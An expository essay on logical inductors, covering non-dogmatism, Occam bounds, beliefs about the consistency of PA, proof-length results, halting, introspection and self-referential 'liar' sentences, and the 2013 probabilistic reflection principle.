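Gaifman showed that prices satisfying these conditions amount to a probability distribution over the completions of Γ. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that includes Γ and contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. The limiting price of φ is the total probability of the completions that contain it. So if Γ proves that φ implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least as high as that of φ, even if both are undecidable.

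### The trader who keeps buying as the price falls

If Γ neither proves nor refutes a sentence, a logical inductor's limiting price for it is strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from a property called non-dogmatism. If Γ doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if Γ doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. Non-dogmatism is a version of Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical falsehoods and truths. The limiting prices satisfy this version, but a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on any finite number of days.

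To see why, suppose Γ doesn't refute φ but the price of φ converges to zero. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader spends less than 50 cents on the first share, less than 25 cents on the second, and less than $1 on all of them together. Since the price converges to zero, the number of shares the trader buys grows without limit.

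Γ may never prove φ, so the trader may never collect anything. But the logical induction criterion measures a trader's net worth in plausible worlds, and because Γ doesn't refute φ, φ is always true in some plausible world. In that world, ten shares are worth $10, and the trader has paid less than $1 for them. Its net worth never falls below −$1 in any world, and it grows without bound in worlds where φ is true. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

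In the full proof, the trader buys the kth share gradually as the price falls from 2^(−k) to half that, which makes its orders continuous. If the prices converge to 1, a similar trader sells shares, risking less than 50 cents on the first sale, less than 25 cents on the second, and so on.

If Γ does refute φ, the strategy fails, because worlds in which φ is true eventually stop being plausible and the trader loses up to $1.

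### Certainty in the limit is provability

If Γ neither proves nor refutes a sentence, a logical inductor's limiting price for that sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. Coherence implies that the limiting price is 1 for every theorem of Γ and 0 for every sentence Γ refutes, and non-dogmatism implies that no other sentence has a limiting price of 0 or 1.

This matters for the Gödelian argument because Gödel's second theorem limits what a machine can be certain of only if certainty behaves enough like provability. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence converges to 1 exactly when its axioms prove the sentence. So a logical inductor over PA cannot become certain in the limit that PA is consistent, though the results described so far don't rule out its converging to a high probability.

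The same applies to any claim that all numbers pass some test. Γ may prove that 0 passes, that 1 passes, and so on, without proving that they all do. Each instance then has a limiting price of 1, and so does the claim that the first million numbers pass, but the limiting price of the general claim is below 1. In *Updating on the observations …*, an online discussion of how checking instances affects the probability of a general claim, one contributor attributes this to nonstandard numbers, which a logical inductor can't rule out. The remaining probability goes to completions in which every ordinary number passes the test and some nonstandard number fails.

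### How extreme the limiting price can be

Non-dogmatism applies to one sentence at a time, but many theories have infinitely many axioms. Suppose a logical inductor starts with only the rules of logic and gives each axiom of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, an independent 50% chance of being true. The probability that the first n axioms are all true is then 2^(−n), which approaches zero as n grows.

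A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that is consistent with Γ, there is some ε > 0 such that every sentence in the sequence has a limiting price of at least ε. We can apply this to the sequence whose nth sentence is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, there is therefore a positive probability that all its axioms are true.

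The theorem doesn't apply if no program can list the sentences. For example, no program can list the true sentences of arithmetic. These sentences form a completion of PA, and every logical inductor over PA gives this completion a limiting weight of zero. If its weight were positive, there would be some true sentence T such that the true completion had more than half the weight of all the completions containing T. Any sentence φ would then be true exactly when P∞(T and φ) was more than half of P∞(T). A program could guess whether φ is true by making this comparison with each day's prices, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. The language of arithmetic can express "the guesses about φ settle on 'true'", so arithmetic could define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

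For a single sentence, the Occam bounds limit how close the price can get to 0 or 1. They depend on the sentence's prefix complexity κ(φ), which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ doesn't refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ doesn't prove φ.

We can get the lower bound by extending the strategy of the trader who buys as the price falls. The trader now has a budget of 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, and these budgets add up to at most $1. If the price of φ fell to a thousandth of its budget, the trader could buy 1,000 shares, which would be worth $1,000 in any world where φ is true. If no constant C worked, the trader could buy a million shares of some other sentence, a billion of another, and so on without limit, so it would exploit the market.

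These bounds are very weak, and in practice they rule out almost no price that anyone would write down. For a sentence with a complexity of 100 bits, 2^(−κ(φ)) is less than 10^(−30), and the value of C is unspecified.

Because the limiting price of an undecidable ψ is never zero, we can ask what the inductor would believe if ψ were true. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can be inconsistent. For example, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, a ratio of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ as an extra axiom. *Universal Inductors*, a post that followed the 2016 paper, applies this idea to an inductor with no axioms. Conditioning that inductor on the theorems of PA gives a logical inductor over PA, and conditioning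 it on the theorems of ZFC gives one over ZFC.

### Choosing the price of an undecidable sentence

It is hard to say what would make 70 cents the right price for a particular undecidable sentence φ. Γ never settles φ, so we can't check the price against an outcome. If the standard were whether φ is true of the ordinary natural numbers, the ideal price would be $1 or $0, and non-dogmatism rules out both. Even if mathematicians adopted φ as a new axiom, that wouldn't show the price was right, because Γ is equally compatible with ¬φ. The only standard left is that the limiting prices must be coherent with each other. If φ has a limiting price of 70 cents, ¬φ must be at 30 cents, and anything that φ implies must be at 70 cents or more.

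The criterion barely constrains the price itself. For any undecidable sentence φ, we can build a logical inductor whose price for φ converges to exactly 70 cents. To do this, we add the trader from the MarketMaker example to the usual algorithm. This trader buys 0.7 − x shares of φ when the price is x dollars, and MarketMaker now sets prices against TradingFirm and this trader together.

1. TradingFirm never loses more than $2, and MarketMaker keeps the total gains of both below $1. So the extra trader is never more than $3 ahead in any plausible world.
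2. Let T be the extra trader's net worth if φ is true, and F its net worth if φ is false. Each day's trade adds (0.7 − x)² to the weighted average 0.7T + 0.3F, so this average is never negative.
3. Since T and F are both at most 3, T can't fall below about −1.3, and F can't fall below −7. The extra trader therefore never loses more than $7.
4. TradingFirm can then gain at most $8, so it doesn't exploit the market. Neither does any efficiently computable trader, so the market is a logical inductor.
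5. The weighted average is also at most 3, so the squares (0.7 − x)² can't add up to more than 3 over all days. The price of φ must therefore converge to 70 cents, and it can be more than 10 cents away on at most 300 days.

We could replace 0.7 with any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 0 or 1, the more the extra trader could lose, and at 0 or 1 the argument fails. The argument also fails if Γ proves φ, because worlds in which φ is false eventually stop being plausible, and then nothing limits F.

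A more general result covers several sentences at once. For any probability distribution over the completions of Γ, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limiting prices within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for those sentences. The proof uses an extra trader with a large budget, as above. MIRI (2016), the research institute where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, listed the result in a newsletter under the title "Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence".

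This freedom doesn't extend to all sentences at once. As a comment on the post *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out, each logical inductor is a computer program, so there are only countably many of them and only countably many sets of limiting prices. There are uncountably many coherent ways to assign probabilities to sentences, so most of them are not the limit of any logical inductor.

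The post itself shows that averaging the prices of two logical inductors doesn't always produce another one. The example uses decidable sentences about one inductor's prices. That inductor prices them at close to 50 cents, while the other, which allows for slower and cleverer traders, gets nearly all of them right. The average price is then about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. Everything priced at about 75 cents is true, so the average is badly calibrated, and a trader can exploit it by buying those sentences.

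Two logical inductors over the same theory can disagree widely about an undecidable sentence, though neither can give it a limiting price of zero. *Universal Inductors* raises the question of whether their disagreement is bounded, so that one inductor's limiting prices are always at least some fixed fraction of the other's.

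## What does a logical inductor believe about the consistency of its own axioms?

PA neither proves nor refutes the statement that PA is consistent, so the logical induction criterion only loosely constrains the probability a logical inductor assigns to it. The criterion constrains the probabilities of statements such as "no proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than a million symbols" much more tightly, because PA can prove or refute each of these by a finite search.

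### Consistency up to a given length

The bounded consistency statement Con(Γ, k) is the claim that no proof of a contradiction in Γ has k or fewer symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short (about 10¹³⁰ for k = 100 and an alphabet of 20 symbols), so a program can check whether each one is a proof of a contradiction. If Γ is consistent, none of them is, and the check can be written out as a proof in Γ, so Con(Γ, k) is a theorem of Γ for each particular k. But the statement that Con(Γ, k) holds for every k is Con(Γ), which a consistent Γ cannot prove.

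Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ learns to believe the bounded statements in a timely manner, even if the bound grows extremely fast. For every computable function f,

P_n(Con(Γ, f(n))) → 1 as n → ∞.

This follows from provability induction, the theorem that the nth member of an efficiently computable sequence of theorems has a price close to 1 by day n. We only have to check that the sequence qualifies:

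1. Each sentence is a theorem. Since f is computable, Γ can work out f(n) and then check every string of at most f(n) symbols.
2. A program can write each sentence down quickly by applying the definition of f to the number n, without computing f(n).

For example, f(n) could be Ack(n, n). In the usual two-argument version of the Ackermann function, Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, which has too many digits to write out. But the expression "Ack(4, 4)" is short, and so is the sentence that uses it as a bound.

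Suppose a program tries a new method of looking for a contradiction in PA on each input n, and always finishes. If PA is consistent, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth method finds a contradiction in PA" converges to 0, however clever the methods are and however long the program takes.

The inductor may never believe all the bounded statements on the same day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero each day, so the price of Con(PA, k) is always zero for all sufficiently large k.

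### Believing a bounded statement and proving it

PA can prove Con(PA, k) more quickly than by checking every string. A proof with k symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for such formulas, though not for all formulas at once. PA can then show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that the rules lead only from truths to truths, so the proof can't end in 0 = 1. Pudlák (1998) reports in *The Lengths of Proofs* that this argument takes a number of symbols polynomial in k, both for PA and for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. The number of strings to check, however, is exponential in k, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.

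The logician Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that these proofs also have a minimum length. For some ε > 0, every proof of Con(Γ, k) in Γ has at least k^ε symbols. Friedman originally estimated ε as 1/4, and *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) gives an argument that improves this to 1/2.

The lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, like the sentences G(n) in the discussion of provability induction. Let δ(j) be a sentence equivalent to "δ(j) has no proof in Γ with at most j symbols". If Γ is consistent, any proof of δ(j) has more than j symbols. But Γ has a short derivation of δ(j) from Con(Γ, k), for a k that is only polynomially larger than j. A very short proof of Con(Γ, k) would therefore give a proof of δ(j) with at most j symbols, which is impossible if Γ is consistent.

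Con(Γ, k) is much shorter than its proof, because we can write k in binary. For example, if we applied the estimate of 1/4 exactly at k = 10¹⁰⁰, k would take 333 binary digits and the proof at least 10²⁵ symbols. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this gap. If Γ could prove "Con(Γ, k) holds for every k", we could substitute any particular k into that proof to get a proof of Con(Γ, k) with only about log k symbols, which is less than Friedman's bound allows when k is large.

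The gap can be enormous when the bound is f(n) for a fast-growing f. Pudlák shows that if Γ proves that f has a value for every input, and can verify those values efficiently, then every proof of Con(Γ, f(n)) in Γ has at least a fixed power of f(n) symbols. For large n, the inductor assigns high probability to Con(Γ, f(n)) by day n, although a deductive process that lists theorems in order of proof length may not produce it until vastly later.

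Γ can prove in about log n symbols that Con(Γ, f(n)) *has* a proof. Pudlák argues that either Γ is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and can prove the statement by checking all the strings. To turn this into an equally short proof of Con(Γ, f(n)) itself, Γ would need a general rule that whatever is provable is true, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

The inductor's confidence shouldn't reassure someone who doubts that PA is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only the bounded statements Con(PA, k) meaningful. If we proved Con(PA, k) from principles she accepts, with k near the limit of what anyone could write out, she might agree that looking for a contradiction in PA was pointless. But Pudlák and others conjecture that such proofs grow faster than any polynomial in k when the principles are weak enough. If they are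 right, any proof that Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

A logical inductor assigns high prices for far larger values of k, but the theorem that justifies those prices assumes that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, eventually no plausible worlds would remain in which to measure a trader's profits. No trader could then exploit any market, so every market would count as a logical inductor over PA.

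### Stronger theories and inconsistent ones

A logical inductor over PA can also learn to trust theories stronger than PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if Γ′ is any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the price of Con(Γ′, f(n)) on day n converges to 1 for every computable f. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA therefore comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within Ack(n, n) symbols. As before, this works because PA can check whether a given string is a proof in ZFC, even though it can't prove most of what ZFC proves.

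PA's proofs of ZFC's bounded consistency are probably much longer than its proofs of its own bounded consistency. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) discusses the conjecture that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then no polynomial in k bounds the length of the shortest proofs of Con(T, k) in S. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so the conjecture would apply to PA's proofs about ZFC. Freund and Pakhomov note that even the case where T is S plus Con(S) would imply P ≠ NP. The inductor's eventual accuracy doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

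Garrabrant and colleagues call these results about consistent theories "unimpressive" on their own, because a reasoner could match them by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. This rule does much worse on inconsistent theories whose contradictions take a long time to find.

Let T_n be PA plus the false axiom that the slow program, which always outputs 0, 1 or 2, outputs 3 on input n. Suppose the quickest way to find the contradiction in T_n is to run the program on input n, which takes until day n². On day 100, a reasoner who follows the simple rule has rejected only the first 10 theories and still believes that the other 90 of the first 100 are consistent. On day 10,000, it is wrong about 9,900 of the first 10,000. It never learns from the earlier contradictions to expect one in the next theory.

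If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of inconsistent theories T_n, a logical inductor's price for "T_n is inconsistent" on day n converges to 1, and its price for "T_n is consistent" converges to 0. Each T_n has a finite proof of a contradiction, and that proof can be verified in Γ, so "T_n is inconsistent" is a theorem of Γ. The convergence then follows by provability induction.

One guarantee covers a consistent theory, and the other covers a list of theories that are all inconsistent. If a list mixes consistent and inconsistent theories and no efficient method separates them, neither guarantee implies that the inductor can tell them apart by day n.

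### Programs that halt and programs that don't

A program that searches for a contradiction in Γ, and stops if it finds one, halts exactly if Γ is inconsistent. The results about consistency are therefore closely related to results about halting. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three things about efficiently computable sequences of programs and inputs:

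- If every program in the sequence halts on its input, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n converges to 1.
- If Γ proves of each program that it never halts, this price converges to 0.
- If none of the programs halts, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" on day n converges to 0 for every computable f, even if Γ can't prove that the programs run forever.

The programs only have to be quick to write down, and can run for any length of time. The third result holds because running each program for f(n) steps lets Γ disprove the claim about it.

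Here is what happens to the prices for three kinds of program, if the inductor's theory is PA:

| nth program | Price of "it halts" on day n | Price of "it halts within 2ⁿ steps" on day n |
|---|---|---|
| Counts to Ack(n, n), then stops | Converges to 1 | Converges to 0 |
| Repeats the same instruction forever | Converges to 0 | Converges to 0 |
| Searches for a contradiction in PA | Converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 | Converges to 0 |

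None of this contradicts Turing's theorem. We can apply the first two results only if we already know that every program on the list halts, or that Γ can prove that none does. The inductor has no general way to tell a program that runs for an extremely long time from one that runs forever, but it learns not to expect either to halt soon.

### The price of the general statement

A program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA can neither prove nor refute that the program halts, so by non-dogmatism the inductor's limiting probability for Con(PA) is strictly between 0 and 1.

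This price need not be high. For any undecidable sentence and any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, some logical inductor gives the sentence that limiting price. So one logical inductor over PA gives Con(PA) a limiting price of 99%, and another gives it 1%. Both satisfy every theorem in this section. Even the second inductor becomes almost certain, by day n, that PA has no contradiction within Ack(n, n) symbols.

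For some consistent theories Γ, the limiting price of "Γ is consistent" is 0. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this price is strictly between 0 and 1, but that holds only if Γ doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The theory PA plus ¬Con(PA), for example, is consistent but unsound. It proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that every theory containing PA, including itself, is inconsistent. An inductor over this theory becomes certain in the limit that its axioms are inconsistent. But since they are consistent, the price of "there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols" still converges to 1 for every computable f.

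### Why the instances don't add up to certainty

It might seem that a reasoner who kept confirming that PA has no contradiction within k symbols, for larger and larger k, should become certain that PA is consistent. Con(PA) implies Con(PA, k), so in ordinary probability theory

P(Con(PA) given Con(PA, k)) = P(Con(PA)) / P(Con(PA, k)).

For example, if Con(PA) has probability 60% and Con(PA, k) has probability 75%, then learning Con(PA, k) raises the probability of Con(PA) to 80%. For a given probability of Con(PA), the increase is larger when Con(PA, k) was less probable.

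Checking that PA has no proof of a contradiction of length k or less doesn't change a logical inductor's limiting price for Con(PA). The statement being checked, Con(PA, k), is a theorem for every k, so its limiting price is already 1. If Con(PA) has a limiting price of 60%, conditioning on Con(PA, k) leaves it at 60%, even if k is Ack(100, 100). On early days, before the inductor prices these theorems near 1, a successful check may raise the price of Con(PA), but these increases can't take the price to 1 in the limit.

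The Gaifman condition requires the probability of a general claim to equal the limit, as k grows, of the probability that its first k instances are all true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that, under this condition, a general claim about the natural numbers that starts with a positive probability approaches certainty as we confirm its instances. If the condition held in the example, the probability of Con(PA, k) would fall towards 60% as k grows, so the ratio would approach 1.

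The logical inductor's probability that PA is consistent stays at 60%. The other 40% goes to completions of PA in which only a nonstandard number codes a proof of a contradiction, and checking ordinary numbers never rules these completions out.

We can't fix this by adding the Gaifman condition to the inductor's other properties. Suppose the limiting prices were coherent and satisfied the condition for every general claim:

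1. PA can settle simple arithmetical claims such as "2 + 3 = 5" by calculation, so all the true ones would have a limiting price of 1.
2. If every instance of a general claim had a limiting price of 1, the general claim would too. A claim that some number has a property would have a limiting price of 1 if one of its instances did.
3. Working up from simple sentences to complicated ones, we would find that every true sentence of arithmetic had a limiting price of 1 and every false one had a limiting price of 0.
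4. The limiting prices come from a computable sequence of prices, so arithmetic can define them. Arithmetic could then define its own truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) traces the difficulty to the Gaifman condition and shows that, given the other usual axioms, the condition follows from assuming that the sentences are about the ordinary natural numbers. Assigning coherent probabilities computably therefore requires dropping that assumption.

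The simple rule of assuming consistency until refuted does better here. It gives Con(PA) probability 1 from the start and, if PA is consistent, never changes it. It eventually gives every consistency statement the right value, which a logical inductor may not do. But the rule only works for claims that a finite search would refute if they were false, and even for those, no computable reasoner can both follow the rule and have coherent limiting probabilities.

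Leaving some probability on ¬Con(PA) also has a use, because it lets us condition the inductor on that sentence.

### From consistency to soundness

Soundness requires more than consistency, and we can ask about it one sentence at a time. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let f be any computable function. A bounded soundness statement for φ_n is

"if φ_n has a proof in Γ of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n".

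Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a theorem about these conditionals, but provability induction implies that the price of the nth conditional on day n converges to 1. It applies because a program can write down each conditional efficiently, using the definition of f, and each is a theorem of Γ. If φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, Γ proves φ_n, and the conditional follows. If it has no such proof, Γ can establish this by checking every string of at most f(n) symbols, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

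Pudlák's paper on the finite domain describes a "finite reflection principle" that covers many sentences at once. For each n, the principle is a single sentence about claims that some fairly short string passes a quick test. It amounts to "any such claim of limited size with a proof of at most n bits is true". If Γ is consistent, this sentence is also a theorem for each n, because Γ can settle each of the finitely many claims by checking. A logical inductor over Γ therefore learns to believe these sentences in a timely manner too.

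But an inductor would believe all of this even if Γ were unsound. For example, PA plus ¬Con(PA) has a very short proof of the false sentence ¬Con(PA), because that sentence is one of its axioms. The corresponding bounded soundness statement is "if ¬Con(PA) has a short proof, then ¬Con(PA)". The theory proves this statement because it proves ¬Con(PA), so the probability the inductor assigns to the statement converges to 1. These statements compare Γ's proofs with what Γ implies about φ_n, which may be false.

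Without the bound, the statement becomes "if φ_n has a proof in Γ, then φ_n". By Löb's theorem, Γ proves this only if it proves φ_n. So if Γ doesn't prove φ_n, the inductor's limiting probability for the unbounded statement is less than 1.

Suppose φ_n is "the program outputs 3 on input n", for the same slow program as before. PA refutes φ_n, so the unbounded statement "if PA proves that the program outputs 3 on input n, then the program does output 3 on input n" is equivalent in PA to "PA does not prove φ_n". This is equivalent to Con(PA), because PA would be inconsistent if it also proved φ_n, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything. An inductor over PA with a limiting price of 1% for Con(PA) therefore has a limiting price of only 1% for the unbounded statement. If we add "in at most Ack(n, n) symbols" after "proves", the price on day n converges to 1.

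## Does a logical inductor know what it currently believes?

A logical inductor could be right about PA and still be wrong about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their results on consistency and halting, because Gödel's and Turing's theorems are centrally about self-reference, not prediction. To answer it, we have to examine the inductor's beliefs about its own prices.

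The inductor is a program, so a theory that can describe programs can describe its prices. "On day n, the price of φ is above 70 cents" is then a sentence of arithmetic. Running the inductor up to day n shows whether the sentence is true, and Γ can prove or disprove it accordingly. It is harder for the inductor to price this sentence correctly on day n itself, while it is still setting the price of φ.

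### The introspection theorem

There is no guarantee for a single sentence on a single day, because the inductor may not yet have learned how sentences about its prices work. The theorem covers sequences. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, and for each day choose a lower bound a_n and an upper bound b_n. Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". Also choose an efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δ_n that shrink to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

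- if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is at most a_n − δ_n or at least b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and today's margin is 1 cent. For large n, if φ_n costs 70 cents, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between 60 and 80, and if φ_n costs 85 cents, it is nearly certain that the price is outside that range. But if φ_n costs 79.5 cents, the inductor may be completely wrong about whether the price is in the range. If the price stayed at 79.5, the margin would eventually fall below half a cent and the inductor would have to get it right, but a price that keeps moving closer to 80 can stay within the margin of 80 forever.

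Provability induction alone doesn't give this result, because it requires an efficiently computable list of theorems. Working out which ψ_n are true means computing the inductor's prices, which takes far longer than polynomial time. But a trader doesn't have to compute the prices, because its strategy is a formula that takes them as inputs. It can buy a share of ψ_n whenever the price of φ_n is well inside the bounds. Every such share will turn out to be worth $1, so, as with provability induction, the price of these shares must approach $1. The trader buys only when the price is well inside the bounds because its formula has to be continuous, which means its orders must shrink gradually to zero near the bounds.

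Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires people to know their own beliefs. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even a gross failure to know them does not necessarily expose someone to a sure loss. A logical inductor is more exposed because the traders betting against it can see its prices.

The inductor can also estimate its price. Its expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1 is

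E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose the price X of φ_10 on day 10 is 73 cents. An inductor that knew this price would assign probability 1 to the eight sentences from "X > 0" to "X > 0.7" and 0 to "X > 0.8" and "X > 0.9". Its estimate of X, the average of these ten probabilities, would be 80 cents. By day 1,000, the rounding error is at most a tenth of a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day n, and the inductor's estimate of that price converges to zero. The same holds for its estimates of its own estimates.

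### "My price is below 80 cents"

Self-knowledge looks dangerous when a sentence is about its own price, like the sentence χ that showed why traders' formulas have to be continuous. For any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, there are sentences χ_n of this kind for which Γ proves

χ_n ↔ P_n(χ_n) < p.

These are probabilistic relatives of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Here is what happens on day n if p is 0.8:

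| Price of χ_n | Is χ_n true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70¢ | Yes | Buy | 30¢ |
| 79.9¢ | Yes | Buy | 20.1¢ |
| 80¢ | No | Sell | 80¢ |
| 90¢ | No | Sell | 90¢ |

Every price is wrong by at least 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n on day n still converges to p, a result they call paradox resistance.

Suppose a trader buys one share at 79 cents or less, sells one at 81 cents or more, and trades a proportionate fraction in between, doing nothing at exactly 80. It waits for each bet to pay out before making another. If the price were outside the range of 79 to 81 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least 21 cents again and again. So from some day onwards the price stays within that range.

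The trader could use a much narrower range, extending only 2^(−n) dollars either side of 80 cents on day n, because the profit on a share doesn't shrink as the price approaches 80 cents. The price is therefore within 2^(−n) dollars of 80 cents for all sufficiently large n.

Each day, the price is still either below 80 cents or not. If it were exactly 80 cents every day, every χ_n would be false, and a trader could earn 80 cents a day by selling. If it were always slightly below 80 cents, every χ_n would be true, and a trader could earn about 20 cents a day by buying. Buyers and sellers break even only if the price is below 80 cents on 80% of days, because a buyer then pays about $80 over 100 days and collects $80. By the theorem on recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χ_n keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. No efficient trading rule can reliably predict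 whether the price will be below 80 cents on a given day.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim is true, you should expect the scanner to show a probability above 80%, which would make the claim false. But if you become confident that it is false, you should expect a reading below 80%, which would make it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a value below 80%.

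These sentences show why the introspection theorem needs its margin. The sentence "the price of χ_n is below 80 cents" is equivalent to χ_n, so the inductor gives it a probability of about 80%, whether or not it is true. Without the margin, the theorem would require that probability to be near 0% or 100%. The inductor knows the price of χ_n to within a tiny amount, but it doesn't know whether the price is below 80 cents.

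This ignorance is temporary, because the inductor's price for χ_n eventually converges to $1 or $0. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can also calculate that day's price exactly and see whether χ_n was true. A stronger inductor can even get the answer right on day n itself. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses liar sentences of this kind to separate its two inductors. As in Lucas's game, an outsider can do something that the machine can't, but here the outsider is another machine with liar sentences of its own.

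### The 2013 reflection principle

The idea of escaping the liar by being slightly unsure of one's own probabilities is older than logical inductors. In 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability" function. The four showed that some coherent assignment of probabilities, Pr, satisfies a reflection principle for every sentence φ of the enlarged language:

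if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post introducing the draft, applies this to the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%":

- If Pr(W) were below 30%, the principle would make it certain that Pr(W) is below 30%. That is what W claims, so Pr(W) would be 100%.
- If Pr(W) were above 30%, it would be certain that W is false, so Pr(W) would be 0.
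- If Pr(W) is exactly 30%, the principle gives certainty only about ranges with 30% strictly inside them, such as 29.99% to 30.01%. It leaves room for a 30% chance that Pr(W) is very slightly below 30%, so there is no contradiction.

The third case depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, we could set a to 30%. The assignment would then give probability 1 to the statement that Pr(W) is at least 30%, so W would have probability 0. The drawback of the strict version is that the assignment can't give probability 1 to any exact value for Pr(W), though it can describe its own values as precisely as we like. A commenter below the post finds this acceptable, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

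The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's to maps whose outputs are sets. It matches each coherent assignment with the set of coherent assignments that are certain of the correct ranges for its values, and the theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't show how to compute such an assignment. MarketMaker avoids this problem because it only has to find an approximate fixed point for finitely many prices.

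One reader of the post noticed that the draft's main theorem, as stated, covered only sentences without the new symbol, so an assignment of only 0s and 1s would satisfy it. This was a typo, and the proof covered the whole language, where sentences like W rule out such assignments. The same reader objected that the draft doesn't show that the language can define Pr. The new symbol therefore stands for an unspecified function, whereas "P_n(φ)" in a sentence about a logical inductor refers to the output of a particular program.

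A coherent assignment can't satisfy the principle by being certain of every range, because it can't be certain that the same probability is both above and below 50%. Another reader worried that the principle runs in only one direction and so would allow this.

A more serious problem arises when an agent uses such an assignment to make decisions. Let G be the sentence "Pr(G) is less than 10%", so that Pr(G) is 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth $9 on average. Option B pays $5. But a commenter argues that the agent could be certain that it will choose B, and also believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. It would then value A at less than $5 and choose B, as it predicted. The reflection principle doesn't prevent this, because it needn't hold conditional on an action the agent is certain not to take.

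*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) points out that the construction also badly fails the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of its instances. For example, there is a 30% chance that Pr(W) is below 30%, and so below it by more than 1/k for some whole number k. But for each particular k, the principle gives probability 0 to a gap of more than 1/k. So the 30% has to go to cases where the gap is smaller than every ordinary fraction. Logical inductors fail the Gaifman condition too, but their prices are ordinary fractions, so a calculation can always settle which side of 80 cents the price of χ_n was on.

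### Can rationality require incoherence?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about credences, or degrees of belief. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) proves that nobody can both obey the laws of probability and know their own credences exactly. Let π be the sentence "my credence in π is not at least 1/2". If your credence in π is at least 1/2, you are certain that it is, so you are certain that π is false and your credence in it should be 0. If your credence is below 1/2, you are certain of that too, so you are certain that π is true and your credence in it should be 1.

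Such cases can arise outside logic. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in this position should not believe that the promotion depends on her credence in this way. But arithmetic proves the corresponding fact about π, so anyone who accepts arithmetic has to believe it.

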